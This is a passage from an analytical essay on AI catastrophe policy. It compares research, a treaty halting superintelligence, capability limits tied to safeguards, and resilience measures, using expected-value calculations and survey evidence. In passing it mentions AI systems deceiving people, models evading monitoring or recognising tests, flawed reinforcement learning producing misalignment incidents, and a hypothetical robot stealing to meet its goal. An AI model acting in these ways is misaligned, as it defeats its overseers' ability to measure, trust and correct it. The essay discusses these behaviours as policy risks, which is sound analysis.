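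If h is the hazard, f is the chance that safeguards fail now, and f′ is that chance after the research, then the research removes h(f − f′) of the risk and the halt removes ⅔hf. The research removes more whenever f′ is less than a third of f, whatever the value of h. The size of the danger affects how much people should be willing to give up for either policy, but which policy they should expect to remove more risk depends on what they think of the safeguards.

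The cost of each policy can change which one a person should support. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, the research 1 and the halt 50. The hazard skeptic should fund the research, which saves 6 units and costs 1, but oppose the halt, which also saves 6 but costs 50. The safeguard skeptic should accept the halt, which saves 570 units. The person in between should start with research, which saves 200 units. Adding a halt would then save only another 33 units, less than the 50 it costs.

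High stakes can make up for a low probability. If the hazard skeptic thought a catastrophe would cause a loss of more than about 8,300 units, a halt would be worthwhile even at a hazard of 1 percent. Someone who counts all the future generations that extinction would prevent might put the loss far higher.

The calculation leaves out the extra time a halt would give researchers. If the safeguard skeptic thinks a few decades would lower the chance of failure from 0.95 to 0.5, the risk after a halt is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 instead of 0.285. But a long halt would delay whatever good the technology would do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later.

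### Preparing for shocks instead of preventing superintelligence

The most developed policy programme from people who doubt the danger is in *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They expect slow economic change and consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea. They also trust ordinary safeguards. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible stole them instead, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it more responsibility. They call deception by AI systems "a mere engineering problem", though an important one.

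Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on *resilience*, a society's capacity to take a shock and keep working. They sort the measures into four groups and expect three of them to help whatever AI turns out to be. One of the three protects institutions that AI could weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets. Another builds knowledge and expertise, for example by funding research on risks and requiring developers to be open about their systems. The third consists of direct defences, including early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.

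The fourth group includes encouraging competition, releasing models openly and making AI widely available to defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these measures might make a superintelligence harder to control, but recommend pursuing them cautiously for now.

They reject *nonproliferation*, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers or bans on open models. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and the cost keeps falling. Restrictions would also concentrate the market. If thousands of products relied on one company's model, a flaw in it would expose all of them, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows once allowed worms to spread between computers.

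Narayanan and Kapoor would also reject the calculation above. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules, but nobody has comparable records or an exact model for AI catastrophe, so estimates vary by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that remain useful even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They add that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

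This is a good reason to distrust precise numbers, but we still have to judge how likely the danger is. If open releases could make a superintelligence harder to control, as their supporters here grant, recommending them makes sense only if one thinks such a system is unlikely or distant. The argument about freedom also has a weakness, because a company that builds a superintelligence makes everyone's safety depend on its judgment that the system is safe, which reasonable people can also reject.

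Doubting an AI takeover doesn't commit anyone to opposing regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is normal technology, discrimination, job losses, inequality and mass surveillance matter far more than catastrophic risks, because they come from people using AI for their own ends. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that their argument does not extend to laws against the harms of existing systems, such as deepfakes and misinformation. Opposition to AI-specific rules is strongest when the rules address catastrophe. Opponents of such rules came together in 2024 during the debate over California's AI safety bill. Some were companies protecting their interests. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, many of the scholars among them objected because the state seemed to be overstepping its authority based on premises they did not share.

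In May 2026 the two replied to the journalist Derek Thompson in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI makes cyberattacks and biological attacks easier. Their claim that AI spreads slowly is little reassurance here, because an attacker can use AI without first reorganising a company. They still prefer resilience to "extraordinary" intervention, which they define by three features: it restricts activity because of anticipated harm, it burdens companies that did not cause the harm, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

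Narayanan and Kapoor's alternatives include using AI to test the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids, paying people who report software flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Most of these measures would be useful even to someone who expects a superintelligence, though few such people would think them enough. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate and that the US government is bad at this. Their programme therefore faces a doubt like the one safeguard skeptics have about AI companies, that the people responsible for a sound measure may fail to carry it out.

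### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Safeguard skeptics who still hope to prevent a catastrophe usually want to make dangerous systems impossible to build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from MIRI, describes how to do this and includes the full text of a draft treaty.

The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. The coalition would limit *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers could not train any model with more than 10²⁴ operations. They would need approval and monitoring for models between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could train smaller ones freely. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would prohibit training it again. People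 could still use existing models.

To enforce the limits, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The coalition would find existing chips through supply records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. It could respond to violations with sanctions and, if those failed, with other action to disrupt the project.

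The treaty would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues call "normally a bad idea". They consider it necessary because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, since 3^4.2 ≈ 100, and developers could then train a model with that ability without any monitoring. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the relevant research, which would make a ban easier to check.

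Narayanan and Kapoor use the same trend to argue against nonproliferation. In their 2026 essay, they say that nuclear controls work partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. Scher and colleagues reply in effect that it does, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips from a highly concentrated supply chain. Both can be right about different periods, since chips are a bottleneck now but will become a weaker one every year unless people also stop improving algorithms. Someone who thinks governments cannot police research should therefore expect the treaty to provide a delay of years, not decades.

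Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would also give up useful AI, end the United States' technological lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. But they think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power more than the treaty would. They admit that no government is ready to sign, that a secret project might succeed anyway, and that new methods needing less compute could defeat the limits. A pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

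Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since nuclear regulators impose strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely. Their proposal therefore doesn't depend on MIRI's own near-certainty of disaster. This is a strong argument for doing something expensive, but it does not by itself favour a halt, because cheaper research might remove the same risk. The case for a halt also depends on their claim that nobody knows how to align advanced AI and that nobody should count on AI systems to work it out.

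MIRI doubts the safeguards in practice rather than in principle, and the treaty fits that doubt. Governments could lift the restrictions after alignment researchers had years of success and experts agreed that their methods worked. Someone who thought safe superintelligence impossible in principle should want a permanent ban. Someone who also thought no ban could hold would have no policy left for preventing the catastrophe and could only decide how to live in the meantime. Hinton's joking advice to be seventy-six expresses that kind of resignation.

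### Limits that rise with the safeguards

Many people think adequate safeguards are difficult but possible to achieve, which would explain why most of the safety researchers in Field's survey wanted AGI, but not soon. Conditional limits suit this view because they let development continue only as fast as safeguards improve.

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal's two principles. Laboratories would agree on the limits and could raise them as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

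More capable systems require better safeguards just to keep the risk of catastrophe the same. That risk is the chance that a model is dangerous multiplied by the chance that its safeguards fail. Suppose society will accept a 1 percent risk. If the next generation of models has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, its safeguards can fail at most one time in ten. If the generation after that has a 50 percent chance, its safeguards can fail at most one time in fifty.

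A limit also has to be set on something measurable. OpenAI favours *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text after *pretraining*, the stage in which it learns from a huge body of writing. Better models score lower. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight, for example, has a perplexity of 8. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that laboratories agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

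Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea four days later and published the company's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he uses pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, and sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) lists these drawbacks with his examples.

The measure doesn't capture what a model gains afterwards from *reinforcement learning*, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower ability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also objects that companies could raise a model's measured loss without weakening it, and that they would put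 more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries more risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some of the recent incidents.

Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the danger but harder to standardise, and the measure of evasion could be unreliable if the model recognises the test.

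Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming. A model that could never write the letter Z might be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z. They also warn of an *overhang*, a stock of better algorithms that companies discover but don't use while the limit holds. Progress could jump if the limit ended suddenly or someone stole the algorithms. They still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even a flawed standard would gain time and could improve later.

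In their proposal, Altman and Brockman have not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. A rule without these details does little to stop companies from racing.

Anthropic made a smaller but more definite commitment on the same day. It will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones, and Amodei said the wait could grow (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). The company had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026).

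The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the wait almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares the companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop. He assumes that six more generations of models will follow once self-improvement takes off, so the waits would add up to 84 days.

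That may be far too little, depending on how much time the safeguards need. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, and so would need an international agreement. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate one. If China refused, he would have the companies resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

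In the essay that Lifland answers, Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the technology has great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. He adds that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI can be built safely, "we would stop". Few people in the debate have tied a policy so openly to a belief about safeguards. He has not said what evidence would change that belief, so nobody can hold the company to the promise.

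### When beliefs don't settle the policy

People called skeptics can want strong measures. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes one skeptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' project as saying, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought policy should be the same whether the chance of 60 percent of humanity dying was 1 percent or 25 percent.

With a world population of about 8 billion, that 1 percent chance amounts to 48 million expected deaths, so the skeptic is right that it would justify a great deal. But the 25 percent chance amounts to 1.2 billion. Any policy justified at 1 percent is also justified at 25 percent, but a policy whose drawbacks are ten times greater than its benefits at 1 percent would be justified only at the higher estimate. The two estimates should lead to the same response only if no useful policy is justified at 25 percent but not at 1 percent, and an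 international halt might be such a policy.

People who fully accept the danger can also reach the same policies as those who doubt it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong" but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct. The essay argues that because AI is so powerful, the United States and its allies must not slow down their defences while their adversaries improve their attacks. A greater danger is then a reason to go faster, if someone fears a rival's AI more than their own.

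Others doubt technical safeguards but doubt a halt to development even more. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping superintelligence would require something like global surveillance, and that even this might not work. They concluded, "So we have to get it right." According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has given a similar reason for competing, which is that he believes the race would happen without him.

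A halt may be worth attempting even if it is unlikely to hold. In the illustrative calculation, a halt lowers the risk by 0.57 for the safeguard skeptic, and research lowers it by 0.018. If the halt had a 10 percent chance of holding and no effect if it failed, it would still lower the risk by 0.057 on average, about three times as much as research. But a failed halt could raise the risk, for example by leaving the field to secret military projects with weaker safeguards. If failure raised the risk from 0.855 to 0.93, the average reduction would be 0.1 × 0.57 − 0.9 × 0.075, or about −0.01, so attempting the halt would slightly increase the risk. People who agree about alignment can therefore disagree about a treaty because they expect different consequences if it fails.

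People who aren't worried about misalignment might support a halt too, since it would also help with mass unemployment and misuse, as Scher and colleagues point out.

### How fear and hope combine

The calculation shows what people would do if they followed their beliefs consistently, but psychologists have also studied what frightened people do in practice. In 1975 Ronald Rogers proposed *protection motivation theory*, mainly to explain how people respond to health warnings. In the original version, the motivation to act is the product of three beliefs: how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how well the recommended action would prevent it. If any of the three is zero, so is the motivation. Rogers later added people's confidence that they can carry out the action and the drawbacks they expect from it.

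In the calculation, the benefit of research is the cost of a catastrophe multiplied by h and by (f − f′), which has the same form as the original product. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that hazard skeptics and people who think nothing will work will both do little, for different reasons. MIRI has lost faith in research but thinks a treaty could succeed, so it is not a counterexample. Support for an action depends on whether people think that particular action will work, so distrust of one safeguard can increase support for another.

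Kim Witte's related 1992 theory predicts that people who feel threatened and see no effective response may try to control their fear instead of the danger, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated. Doubt about the safeguards could then cause doubt about the danger. Bengio's explanation of why he once played down the risks partly fits this theory, although he also believed then that others would find fixes.

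Research on climate change offers a closer comparison. In 2014 Stuart Capstick and Nick Pidgeon used discussion groups and a survey of 500 people in the United Kingdom to separate two kinds of scepticism. *Epistemic* scepticism, which resembles hazard skepticism, is doubt about climate change as a scientific and physical phenomenon. *Response* scepticism, which resembles safeguard skepticism, is doubt that action against climate change will work. Response scepticism was more strongly associated with a lack of concern.

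The pattern looks reversed among prominent people in the AI debate, where those with the least faith in technical safeguards, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, are among the most alarmed. But people who despair of every remedy and stop thinking about AI don't become prominent in that debate, so the wider public may be more like Capstick and Pidgeon's respondents. Their survey also can't show which belief came first, since people who don't care about climate change may say that nothing works because it excuses them from acting.

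No published experiment seems to have tested whether beliefs about the danger and about the safeguards combine in this way for existential risk from AI. The Harvard audience still overwhelmingly wanted the risk to be a global priority after hearing Soares, which doesn't look like resignation. But no comparison group heard the same warning with a different message about remedies.

A proper test would randomly assign people to read that the danger is large or small, and that safeguards are promising or hopeless. Researchers would then ask separately about research funding, conditional limits and a halt, and check weeks later whether anyone had acted, for example by writing to a legislator. If Witte is right, among people told that the danger is large, those told that safeguards are hopeless should be more likely to dismiss the warning than those told that safeguards are promising. If people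 reason as in the illustrative calculation, those told that the danger is large and safeguards are hopeless should support a halt most strongly.
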